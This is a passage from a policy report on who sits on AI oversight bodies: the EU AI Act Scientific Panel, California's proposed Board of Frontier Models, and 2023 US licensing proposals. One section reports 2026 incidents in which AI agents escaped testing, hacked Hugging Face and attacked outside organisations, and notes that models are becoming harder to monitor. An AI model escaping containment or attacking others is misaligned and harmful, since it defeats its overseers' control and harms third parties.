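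The change from the draft matters most for a former employee of an AI company who has kept her shares. The draft would have excluded her. The final regulation probably would not, because she is no longer an employee and owning shares is not in itself the kind of contract the bar seems to cover. An official might see it differently if she is still bound by a confidentiality or shareholders' agreement with the company. She must declare the job if it ended within the past five years, and the shares if they are worth more than €10,000 in any one company or carry at least 5% of the votes.

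Her interest could be direct, because an alert may lead to an investigation, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officials could stop her from working on matters involving her old employer, but a judgement against one of its competitors might also affect the value of her shares. The AI Act itself requires independence from any provider, without the qualification in the regulation, so there is a good argument that officials should reject an applicant with a large holding even though the regulation does not expressly bar her.

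A civil-society analyst with no income from AI companies passes the independence check most easily. Her employer may have campaigned for heavy fines, and she must declare any role in which she "represented interests or defended an opinion" on AI. But the employment bar covers only AI providers, so a campaign group can keep employing her while she serves on the panel. Read literally, the bar also doesn't cover an employee of a trade association or a partner in a law firm that AI companies hire. For these people, the only safeguards are the general duty of impartiality and an official's review of the declaration form.

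The published documents do not fully show how officials have handled such cases. The European Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interest on its website, including the grants, past jobs and shareholdings they reported. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the officials' assessments or any restrictions they impose. Readers may therefore learn that a member has a grant from a company but not whether she may work on that company's models. Publishing the restrictions next to the declarations would be an easy improvement and would help the Commission answer critics such as ICCL.

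### The sixty members

Most of the members appointed in June 2026 work at universities, according to the European Commission. The others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The Commission gives no figures for these groups. According to *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*, from Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, three members come from the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Panel recommended one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its chair. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern machine learning, also sits on the Panel.

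Panel member Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. CAIS (2026) announced his appointment much as organisations announced their seats on the Forum. Legally, however, CAIS has no seat, because members serve in a personal capacity. Mazeika would remain a member if he left for a university, and CAIS cannot replace him or tell him how to vote. This does not make his opinions neutral, since an employee is likely to share many of the views of the organisation he chose to work for.

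The regulation also sets nationality quotas. If suitable candidates apply, the Panel must include between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. People from these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats (48 of 60). Zenner blamed the quotas on the member states, which had to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rule to choose the best people.

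The Commission kept closely to the quotas. Its list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, who together hold 49 seats. The other 11 seats, one short of the maximum, went to people from elsewhere, including Canada, the United States, Britain and China. The quotas apply to nationality and not to residence, so the Commission can choose experts who live outside the country they count towards. Mazeika, for example, counts as one of the two Lithuanians. Members do not represent their countries on the panel.

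### Alerts and information requests

The Panel can use its formal powers only when enough members support the step. For a full Panel of 60, the thresholds in the European Commission's regulation are equivalent to the following numbers of members.

| Step | Support needed | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office |
| Ask for information from a provider | A rapporteur with the backing of 20 members | The AI Office, before the Commission issues the request |
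| Ask for a hearing with stakeholders | 3 members | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 members | The secretariat, which must agree |

An alert requires the support of a simple majority of all 60 Panel members, including those who don't vote. If 20 members miss the vote, 31 of the other 40 still have to support the alert, and 30 members can block one by not voting. The Panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach, because they have to cover voting by "silence procedure", which counts members as agreeing unless they object by the deadline.

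The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert after receiving a complete version. It may then close the alert without acting, or it may demand information from the company, evaluate the model or take stronger measures. It must inform the AI Board before taking any of these measures. The Panel is therefore an advisory body, although an alert is harder to overlook than an ordinary opinion because the Office must decide how to respond.

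Requests for information need fewer supporters but face more checks. A rapporteur must explain why the task would be impossible without the documents and show that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. If the Office agrees, the Commission sends the request, and only the rapporteur and contributors, not the rest of the Panel, see the answer.

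Panel members can begin an alert without permission, but only a rapporteur can ask for a company's documents, and the secretariat chooses the rapporteurs. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Members who suspect that a model is dangerous may therefore need the Office's co-operation twice before they see any evidence from inside the company. They can still rely on published research and their own tests, which may be enough for some models.

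ICCL had asked for deadlines and for publication of the AI Office's decisions on the Panel's requests. The final regulation includes the two-week limit, although the Office can delay its start by asking for more details. The Office must give the Panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, and must report regularly to the AI Board on these requests. But the regulation does not require the Office to publish its decisions, so the public may never learn of a refusal.

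### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

The Panel's first major work concerned AI agents that had escaped from tests. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Virkkunen called the Panel to a special meeting on 9 October, which covered whether models are becoming harder to monitor and whether AI might speed up its own improvement. She also told members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Panel member who works as an evaluator could therefore end up advising on failures at their own organisation or a similar one, even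 with no prohibited tie to a provider.

The AI Office first asked the largest companies about their safety measures, their use of outside testers and how they monitored models already on the market. After the companies replied, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, Virkkunen told ECO. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

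The Panel helped write the questions about the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The evidence that the Panel contributed to the first round is weaker. Punto Informatico reported that the AI Office had followed the experts' advice, but the Commission credits them only with helping on the questions about the incidents.

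It is hard to judge how much the Panel changed, since competent officials would have asked about the number of incidents anyway. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also lists a question about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which may be a better sign of the Panel's influence because the Panel had discussed that subject on 9 October. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert and describes the requests as the AI Office's own. So far, the Panel has had its effect through ordinary advice, at a meeting that a commissioner called, and it is not yet clear what its formal powers can achieve.

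The episode does show the value of keeping providers off the Panel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all have seats on the Forum. If the Commission had asked the Forum to draft the questions, two of the companies under scrutiny and the victim of one attack could have taken part. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. If the cases go ahead, the companies' lawyers will have good reason to examine the Panel's declarations of interest.

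### People without a seat on the Panel

No member of the Panel is accountable to a constituency, and the Panel has no lay seats. A union cannot recall a member who ignores AI's effects on jobs, and a disability organisation cannot appoint a member. A retired head teacher or a call-centre agent whose employer is introducing an AI system would fail the test of scientific impact.

For much of the Panel's work this seems right. Whether a test reliably detects a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is a technical question, and a member with voters or donors to please might answer it less honestly. Other parts involve choices about values. At its meeting on 23 November, the Panel discussed its future work on cyber risk, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on harmful manipulation. Experts can measure how far a chatbot changes people's opinions, but they have no special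 authority on how much persuasion a society should accept.

Defenders of the design can reply that stakeholders have other ways to be heard. The Panel can hold hearings with them on particular themes, and the Commission must publish a list of participants and the conclusions. Stakeholders also have their own seats on the Forum. Uuk reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, attended the Forum's November meeting to discuss how the Panel and the Forum could work together.

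The reply is reasonable for organisations that can speak for themselves. But hearings take place only if Panel members want them, and the stakeholders who attend cannot vote on an alert. Members must keep what they learn from a provider confidential, so a consumer group at a hearing may not know which facts its evidence needs to address. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, not the Panel, and it cannot issue an alert. Neither route helps the head teacher much, because the hearings are for stakeholders and the Forum requires recognised expertise in AI.

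## Who would have sat on California's Board of Frontier Models?

California's Board of Frontier Models would have had more authority than either EU body, because state rules on the most powerful AI models could not have taken effect without its approval. The Board was part of SB 1047, a state bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and hire an outside auditor every year. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

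### Nine seats and three appointing authorities

Section 11547.6 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have given the Board nine members from January 2026.

| Seat | Who appoints | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the open-source community | Governor | Yes |
| A member of the AI industry | Governor | Yes |
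| An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor | Yes |
| An expert in AI safety | Governor | Yes |
| An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor | Yes |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| Two members with no stated qualification | Senate Rules Committee | No |

Five of the nine seats would have required specialist knowledge. Two would have gone to interest groups, one to the AI industry and one to the open-source community of developers who publish software and models for anyone to copy and change.

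The bill reserved no seat for consumers, workers, civil society or lay people. The AI safety seat might have gone to someone from an advocacy group, but for their expertise, not their advocacy. Only the Senate Rules Committee's two seats were open to anyone, because the drafters left them undefined. The committee could have chosen the retail workers' union official, the digital-rights lawyer, the retired head teacher or two more machine-learning engineers. The head teacher would therefore have had a chance of a seat, which neither EU body offers her.

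### Members of an industry who could not speak for it

The bill named two seats after interests but barred their holders from representing those interests. Every member had to be "free of direct and indirect external influence" and could not "seek or take instructions from another". Members also could not hold a job, paid or unpaid, that was incompatible with their duties, or have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board".

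The ban on instructions closely resembles the one for the EU's Scientific Panel, and it would have made all nine members trustees rather than delegates. In the European Commission's terms, the industry member would have had the label of a Type B representative but the duties of an independent Type A expert. The label would have indicated the member's background, and so what they were likely to know and take for granted, but they would not have represented the industry.

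The financial rule would have made the industry seat hard to fill. The section does not define a financial interest, and it leaves some doubt about which entities the Board regulates, since a separate state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have written the rules. The regulated entities are most naturally read as developers of covered models and the firms that audit them, because the rules that needed the Board's approval would have bound both.

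An employee of a leading AI lab who owns shares in it would clearly fail. Selling the shares would probably not be enough, because she would still depend on the lab for her salary and her manager could tell her what to do. Unpaid leave would not be enough either if she were due more shares on her return.

The founder of a company that trains no covered model would pass. Suppose she sells legal software built on another firm's model. The bill's rules would not apply to her company, but costly audits might raise the price she pays her supplier. She would therefore have a commercial interest in the rules, but not, in the ordinary sense, a financial interest in the supplier.

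She could have a conflict of interest if her company also trains large models. Suppose it spends $150 million on a model that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is covered under the bill's initial threshold, so she can't sit on the Board. If the Board later raises the threshold to 10²⁷, her company is no longer covered and she becomes eligible. Once on the Board, she would vote every year on whether to keep the threshold above her own company's model, and she could lose her seat if the Board lowered it.

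A retired engineer could have sat on the board if he had sold his shares in his old lab, which can be difficult when the company is private. The bill had no waiting period, so he could have joined a month after leaving the lab. He might not have counted as "a member of the artificial intelligence industry" once retired, though an appointing governor would probably have read the phrase broadly enough to include him. He may be the best candidate of the three because he knows firsthand how a lab works, although in this field his knowledge would soon be out of date.

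The industry seat would therefore probably have gone to someone outside the leading labs, or to someone who had left one. OpenAI and Google, which have seats on the EU's Advisory Forum, could not have sent their own staff. This would have protected the Board's independence from the companies with the most at stake. But a start-up founder may want quite different rules from a large developer, so she might not have represented the industry's views well, even informally.

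The same rule would have affected the other seats unevenly. It would have excluded a professor with a part-time job at a lab, but might have allowed one whose university received a research grant from the lab, because a payment from a company is not obviously an interest in it. The section also sets no minimum value for an interest, whereas applicants to the EU's Scientific Panel need not declare small shareholdings. Read literally, the rule could have disqualified even the head teacher for having a retirement fund that holds shares in Google's parent company, though officials would presumably have chosen a more sensible interpretation.

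The financial test would have been less of an obstacle for campaigners. The digital-rights lawyer owns no part of an AI developer and might have kept her job, provided that her campaigning did not count as incompatible with her duties on the Board. She would have had to ignore her organisation's instructions but could still have held all of its views. The rules for the EU's Panel also restrict financial interests more than views, although California's bar on such interests was stricter than the regulation the Commission finally adopted.

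### Independent, but easy to dismiss

Members would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for no more than eight consecutive years. A governor could not have told the AI safety expert how to vote, but could have dismissed that expert at any time without giving a reason. That power would have made the ban on instructions much weaker. The Governor could also have appointed the Board's executive officer, who would have run its administration on the same terms.

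Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected mainly to political control of the board, which had five seats in the earlier version it examined. Every seat depended on the Legislature, through either direct appointment or Senate confirmation, so a party that controlled the Legislature would control the regulator and, indirectly, California's AI industry. Context Fund called this "governance by politicians rather than governance by scientists".

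The final version did not remove this dependence, since all nine seats still involved the Legislature. But confirmation is a weaker power than the objection implies. The Senate can reject a governor's candidate but can't choose one, and only the Governor could have dismissed those five members. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, expected confirmation to matter so little that the five would in practice be the Governor's appointees. That seems closer to how the Board would have worked, though politicians would still have been in charge.

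Dismissal at will also has a democratic argument in its favour. Voters who disliked the Board's decisions could have blamed the Governor and legislators who chose its members and could replace them. Members of the EU's Panel are much further removed from any election. But dismissal at will leaves an expert with an unwelcome opinion little protection, and the bill might have provided more by giving members fixed terms.

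### What the Board could have blocked

The Government Operations Agency had to produce two regulations and a set of guidance by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Board had to approve each of them before it could take effect.

| What the Agency would have written | Its force | If the Board had refused the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation updating the computing thresholds for covered models | Binding | The bill's own thresholds would have stayed in force |
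| Regulation on audits | Binding | Auditors would still have had to follow best practices |
| Guidance on preventing critical harms | Developers had to consider it | Developers would have relied on federal and industry guidance |

Refusing approval could have helped or hurt the industry, depending on the rule. A model was covered only if it passed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, and the Agency could change only the first. According to thezvi, 10²⁶ operations would very probably cost less than $100 million by 2027. Any model expensive enough to be covered would then use more than 10²⁶ operations, so lowering the computing threshold would add no models, while raising it could exempt some. The Board would therefore have kept more developers under the law by refusing to raise the threshold. Refusing the audit rules would have helped developers, at least if they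 preferred vague standards to strict ones.

The Board could have rejected draft regulations but could not have written its own. It also could not have investigated a company or stopped it from releasing a model, and the state's Attorney General would have enforced the law. Members who wanted stricter audits could only have turned down a lenient draft and waited for a better one. The Agency's audit rules and guidance would also have had to be consistent with federal guidance.

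Consumers and workers had no guaranteed say in the drafting either. For the thresholds and the audit rules, the Agency had to consider input from stakeholders, "including" academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The list did not name unions or consumer groups, though the Agency could have considered their input too.

Section 11547.6 does not set a quorum or the number of votes needed for approval. If approval took five of the nine votes, some likely alliances would have had the following strength.

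| Possible alliance | Votes | Short of five by |
|---|---|---|
| All the Governor's appointees | 5 | 0 |
| The three named experts and the two academics | 5 | 0 |
| The three named experts and both Rules Committee members | 5 | 0 |
| All the Legislature's appointees | 4 | 1 |
| Industry, open source and both academics | 4 | 1 |
| Industry, open source and both Rules Committee members | 4 | 1 |
| Both Rules Committee members alone | 2 | 3 |

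The Governor's five appointees would have had enough votes to approve any rule, but they were unlikely to vote together, since the AI industry member and the AI safety expert might often have disagreed. The specialists' majority looks more important. If the weapons, safety and infrastructure experts agreed with the academics, they could have approved a rule over everyone else's objections. The industry and open-source members would have needed three allies to either approve or block a rule.

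If the Senate Rules Committee had appointed a union official and a consumer advocate, they too would have needed three more votes for a majority on the nine-member board. Those votes would most plausibly have come from the named experts, who might also have wanted strict audits. The two could have mattered in a close vote, but they could not have blocked anything by themselves. Absences might have reduced the number of votes needed. If five members made a quorum and a majority of those present could decide, three people could have approved a regulation.

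### From a Division to a Board of nine

Early versions of SB 1047 created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, but no board. Amendments in June 2024 added the Board, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains why. The committee wanted to let the Division accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds. The Division would then have decided both which companies the law covered and how strictly to apply it, so the committee put a five-member Board above it.

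The Governor would have appointed three members, one each from the open-source community, industry and academia. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each, with no stated qualifications. The committee hoped that mixed perspectives would keep the Division "fair and free of bias". It also wanted public participation, but the three seats with stated qualifications would all have gone to people who build or study AI.

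The bill's known supporters and opponents may help to explain this choice. Trade associations had opposed the bill, and open-source developers worried that they would have to build a shutdown switch into models they gave away. Supporters included the Californian branch of the service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, were willing to support the bill if it was amended. The committee gave seats to the groups that feared the regulator and left out those that wanted one. This makes sense as a way to reassure opponents, but it poorly represents the range of people AI affects.

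The California Legislature's version of 3 July kept the five seats and set no eligibility rules for them, so that section would not have barred a lab executive with a large shareholding from the industry seat. The later bans on instructions and financial interests changed that seat more than the increase in the number of seats did.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly's Appropriations Committee to remove the Division. The company argued that the new state agency would have a broad but vague mandate and no first-hand experience of developing frontier models, and that it might follow a political agenda. It proposed letting the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models after public notice and comment. Anthropic's letter referred to all of section 11547.6, which also contained the Board, so read literally, its request would have removed both bodies.

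The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted half of this. In mid-August he dropped the Division and moved its three most important tasks to the Agency, but he kept the Board to oversee them. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener dropped the Division because stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Money may have mattered too, because Pluribus News reported that removing the Division would probably make the bill cheaper when California's budget was under strain.

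The same amendments enlarged the Board from five members to nine. Calvin explains that this added expertise in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety, but does not name anyone who had asked for it. Anthropic's July letter had not asked for it. One plausible reason is that, without the Division's staff to supply technical knowledge, the members themselves had to be able to tell whether the Agency's drafts made sense.

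A late change reserved the Speaker's two seats on the Board for AI academics. When thezvi read the August text, the Legislature's four appointees still needed no qualifications. Those four would have been one short of a majority, although he remarked that the majority could be almost anyone. The Assembly presumably made the change on 22 August, when it last amended the bill according to FastDemocracy (2024), six days before passing it by 48 votes to 16. The change halved the number of seats that a union official or a lay person could have held.

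### Labour and consumers on the CalCompute consortium

The drafters did know how to write seats for workers and consumers, because they did so a page later. Section 11547.6.1 created a consortium of 14 members to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller companies access to computing power. The California Legislature required the members to come from five groups:

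- universities, other research institutions and national laboratories
- labour organisations whose workers were affected
- stakeholder groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest advocates
- experts in technology and AI
- staff of other state departments, as necessary

The Secretary of Government Operations would have chosen eight members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers three each. The bill did not divide the seats among the five groups, so labour might have received only one. It also did not forbid these members to take instructions or have financial interests. The union official could have openly represented her union in an ordinary stakeholder seat on the consortium. The head teacher would have had more difficulty getting a seat, since she fits none of the groups.

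The consortium would only have produced a framework and recommendations for the Legislature, and only if the state budget funded it. Workers and consumers would have had seats on the consortium but not on the Board, whose approval would have been required.

The difference can reasonably be defended for computing thresholds, which look like a matter for engineers, whereas a public computing cluster raises obvious questions about jobs and access. But the Board's members would also have approved guidance on what makes a risk of mass casualties "unreasonable", and that depends partly on how much danger people are willing to accept in return for the technology's benefits.

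### The reaction, and SB 53

Most of the public argument was about the Division and developers' liability rather than the Board. According to thezvi, the Division's critics included the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who warned that new regulators look for more to regulate. In thezvi's view, that worry became much weaker once only the Board remained.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It was still uneasy that the Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, and that poorly designed audits might miss the main safety questions. The letter does not mention the Board, although no audit rule could have taken effect without the Board's consent. Anthropic may have seen the Board as a minor check or expected it to follow the Agency.

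The industry seat did not win over the bill's business opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued for a coalition after the August amendments, still described the bill as fundamentally flawed and urged legislators to vote against it. The coalition wanted a national approach to AI, which a state board could not provide, however its seats were assigned.

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a working group that Anthropic describes as academics and industry experts. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a narrower bill without a Board of Frontier Models, and Newsom signed it in 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and transparency reports and lets the Attorney General seek penalties if they don't, but it does not make them liable for the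 harm their models cause. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's annual audit rules, which would have needed the Board's approval, but keeps the CalCompute consortium.

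## Who would have run the US AI licensing agencies proposed in 2023?

The main proposals in Congress in 2023 were for new federal regulators. Their sponsors either put five full-time commissioners in charge or did not specify who would run the agency. No proposal reserved a governing seat for industry, civil society or lay people, although one bill added an advisory council on which technology companies would have held a third of the seats. Congress passed none of these proposals.

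### The hearing of May 2023

Specialists had talked for years about licensing AI through an "FDA for AI", according to Lenhart's *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023). The name refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The idea gained wider attention on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, discussed it before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman supported regulation and a new agency for AI, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023).

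A licensing agency can keep new companies out of a market, an objection that Lenhart reports critics often raise against schemes that require approval before release. A licence might require testing and lawyers, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a start-up could. OpenAI's competitors therefore had their own reasons to care who would run the agency.

Three proposals followed within about four months.

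| Proposal | Who would have run the regulator | Licence | Reach into AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet and Welch, May) | Five commissioners | None | AI services that count as digital platforms |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren and Graham, July) | Five commissioners | For dominant platforms | Probably AI services with very many users and high sales |
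| Bipartisan framework (Blumenthal and Hawley, September) | Not specified | For advanced or high-risk AI models | The models themselves |

The September framework came closest to proposing a licensing agency for AI, but it had the least detail on who would run it. The two bills provided for commissioners, but their sponsors wrote them mainly to regulate online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces.

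### An oversight body without named leaders

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard testimony from Altman, proposed an "independent oversight body" in a framework released by Blumenthal's office. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have had to register with it. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants and would have kept a public database of models and their failures.

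The senators did not specify how this body's leaders would be chosen. It could have had a single director, a bipartisan commission or a board of stakeholders. "Independent" could have meant independent of the companies, of the president or of both. The senators also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, but an authority can refuse a licence, whereas registration may only require completing a form. Who led the body would have mattered less if it had little power to refuse applications.

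Their only requirement for personnel was that they "must be subject to strong conflict of interest rules". They wanted these rules to limit capture and the "revolving door", in which officials move between a regulator and the companies it oversees. If the rules covered the body's leaders as well as its staff, an AI company's employee could hardly have served. The digital-rights lawyer would have had less difficulty, as with California's Board.

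Under the framework, the body would also have monitored AI's effects on employment. The retail workers' union official would have had a good deal to contribute on that subject, but the framework gave her no formal role. Some of these gaps are normal in a short outline, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited news reports that a bill based on the framework would follow. But the senators had already decided on licences, audits and lawsuits, and they left the question of who would lead the body for later.

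### Bennet and Welch's commissioners

Senator Michael Bennet first proposed a platform commission in 2022 and reintroduced the bill with Senator Peter Welch two days after the hearing. Axios reported that the new version dealt more explicitly with AI. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) would have let the president appoint five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and choose one as chair. No more than three could have belonged to the same party. They would have served five-year terms and could have stayed on until the Senate confirmed a successor.

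Neither commissioners nor their spouses, parents, siblings or children could have had a financial interest in a company that the commission significantly regulated, or in that company's direct competitors. The ban would have covered jobs as well as shares, so on a plain reading, a candidate whose brother worked at Google would have been ineligible. The commission could have waived the ban for staff with minimal interests, but not for commissioners.

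Unlike California's SB 1047, which left "financial interest" undefined, this bill listed what the commission should weigh when deciding whether a company was close enough to the regulated business that commissioners could not hold shares in it. The factors included the company's revenue from that business, how far the commission's actions could affect the company, and how the public perceived its activities. A commissioner could probably have kept shares in a supermarket with a small online shop.

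Commissioners could not have held any other job while in office. The bill set no waiting period afterwards, so a commissioner could have gone to work for a platform soon after leaving, subject only to general federal limits on lobbying by former officials.

The bill did not require commissioners to know anything about technology. They had to be US citizens who met the rules on financial interests, outside work and party balance. A president could lawfully have nominated a retired head teacher, though presidents usually choose lawyers, officials and congressional staff for such posts. Technical knowledge was to come from the staff. The commission had to give priority to hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science, and to set up a research office with at least 20 employees.

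A commissioner's seat is therefore not a stakeholder, expert or lay seat. A commissioner cannot represent a company, need not be an expert, and becomes a full-time professional regulator once appointed, even if she was an outsider before.

### The Code Council

Organised interests would have had seats on a separate 18-member Code Council, which would have drafted codes of behaviour and technical standards for platforms, including standards for algorithms. The commission's chair would have appointed the members for three-year terms, with the commission's approval.

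| Seats | Who could have held them | Financial interest in regulated companies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Representatives of digital platforms or their associations, at least three from the most important platforms or associations that include them | Allowed |
| 6 | Representatives of non-profit public-interest groups, academics and other experts without commercial affiliations | Barred, unless the commission waived a minimal interest |
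| 6 | Technical experts, for example in engineering, machine learning or media studies | Barred, with the same exception |

The drafters accepted that platform representatives would have a stake in their platforms, and they allowed only the members in the platforms' six seats to have one. Those seats would have been easier to fill than the industry seat on California's Board, and everyone present would have known which members spoke for companies.

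The second group had six seats for civil society and experts, with no fixed split between them, so the chair could have appointed six campaigners or six law professors. All six needed "demonstrated expertise" in technology policy, consumer protection, privacy or another relevant area. The head teacher would not have qualified. The union official might have, if the chair had regarded labour as a relevant area and a union as a public-interest group. Someone without the expertise needed to advise the commission as a council member could still have joined the commission itself, which made the rules.

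The bill did not specify how many votes the council needed to recommend a code. If the rule had been a majority of all 18 members, a recommendation would have needed ten votes, and nine members could have blocked it. The six platform representatives would have needed four more votes to pass a code they liked and three more to block one they disliked. Since neither the platforms nor the public-interest group could have won alone, the technical experts' votes would often have decided the outcome. That makes sense for deciding whether two messaging services can exchange data securely, but less sense for a code on designing products for children, where an engineer may know how a feature works but has no better claim than a parent to decide whether a child should have it.

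The platform and public-interest groups would also have shared the council's leadership. One would have supplied the chair and the other the vice-chair, swapping every year. The technical experts could not have held either post. The EU's Advisory Forum has a similar arrangement for its co-chairs.

The council could only have recommended codes to the commission. Its members would have had between 180 and 360 days to develop a code, during which anyone could have sent in comments. They would then have voted on it, and could have attached minority views. The commission would have invited a second round of comments before adopting, changing or rejecting the proposal, and would have had to explain its decision publicly. In the EU, Article 67 does not require the Commission to give reasons when it declines the Forum's advice.

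The council's position was a little weaker in the bill than in the sponsor's summary of it. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) describes a process that the council could start, with a decision from the commission within 90 days. In the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, a council vote only allows the commission to start the process. The 90-day limit applies only to the comment period. The commission has no deadline for its decision, so it could have left a proposed code it disliked undecided for years.

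### How far the platform commission reached AI

The bill covered online services that connect users with each other or with goods and services, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". ChatGPT would probably have been covered, because it supplies such content to users. The commission was to promote algorithms that were "fair, transparent, and safe", and it could have obtained information from any platform under its authority.

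The bill's strongest tools were less suited to chatbots. It directed the commission to consider special rules on auditing and explaining algorithms, but only for "systemically important" platforms. To qualify, a platform would have needed significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts. A chatbot that talks to each person separately might not have qualified, however many people used it. The bill would not have required companies to get a licence or the commission's approval before releasing a model.

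### Warren and Graham's licensing office

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licences in the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). The bill would have created a federal commission to regulate platforms on competition, transparency, privacy and national security. The commission would have had five members, as Techdirt (2023) noted in a hostile review. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* compared the proposed commission to the Federal Communications Commission. The president appoints that agency's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party.

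According to Lenhart, the bill included an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. A platform would have needed a licence once its monthly users and annual sales passed set levels. Its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would then have jointly certified each year that it complied with the law. The office could have revoked the licence of a company that engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" and did nothing to correct it.

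Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a licence that made testing before release a condition. Under the Warren-Graham bill, companies would have needed a licence because of their size, and the office would have looked at their conduct. Lenhart thought the bill's definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, because it covered services that let users search or query large volumes of information. But a small laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers would not have needed a licence, while a large shopping site with no advanced AI would have. Smaller AI companies would still have had to follow the bill's privacy rules, which included a duty not to design services likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury.

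The choice between size and risk affects who should sit on the regulator. Officials can check a platform's sales and user numbers with ordinary accounting, but they need people who understand the tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Lenhart, who was undecided about licensing, doubted that one agency could do this alone, because online platforms have so many uses that assessing their risks takes expertise from across the government.

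The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US SB2597* (2023) lists no later action.

### The case for and against commissioners

Both platform bills followed an old American model in which commissioners work full time for a salary and get their authority from presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. Congress writes their statute and controls their budget. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, the Bennet-Welch bill would also have had the president appoint an independent panel after five years to report to Congress on whether the commission should continue.

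Stakeholders influence such a commission from outside. Before it makes a rule, federal law normally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. The head teacher may comment on the same terms as Google, but Google can pay lawyers and economists to write a 200-page comment, while the head teacher may never hear of the rule. The Code Council would have reduced that gap for organised non-profits by giving them a regular place in the drafting, but the head teacher could not have joined it.

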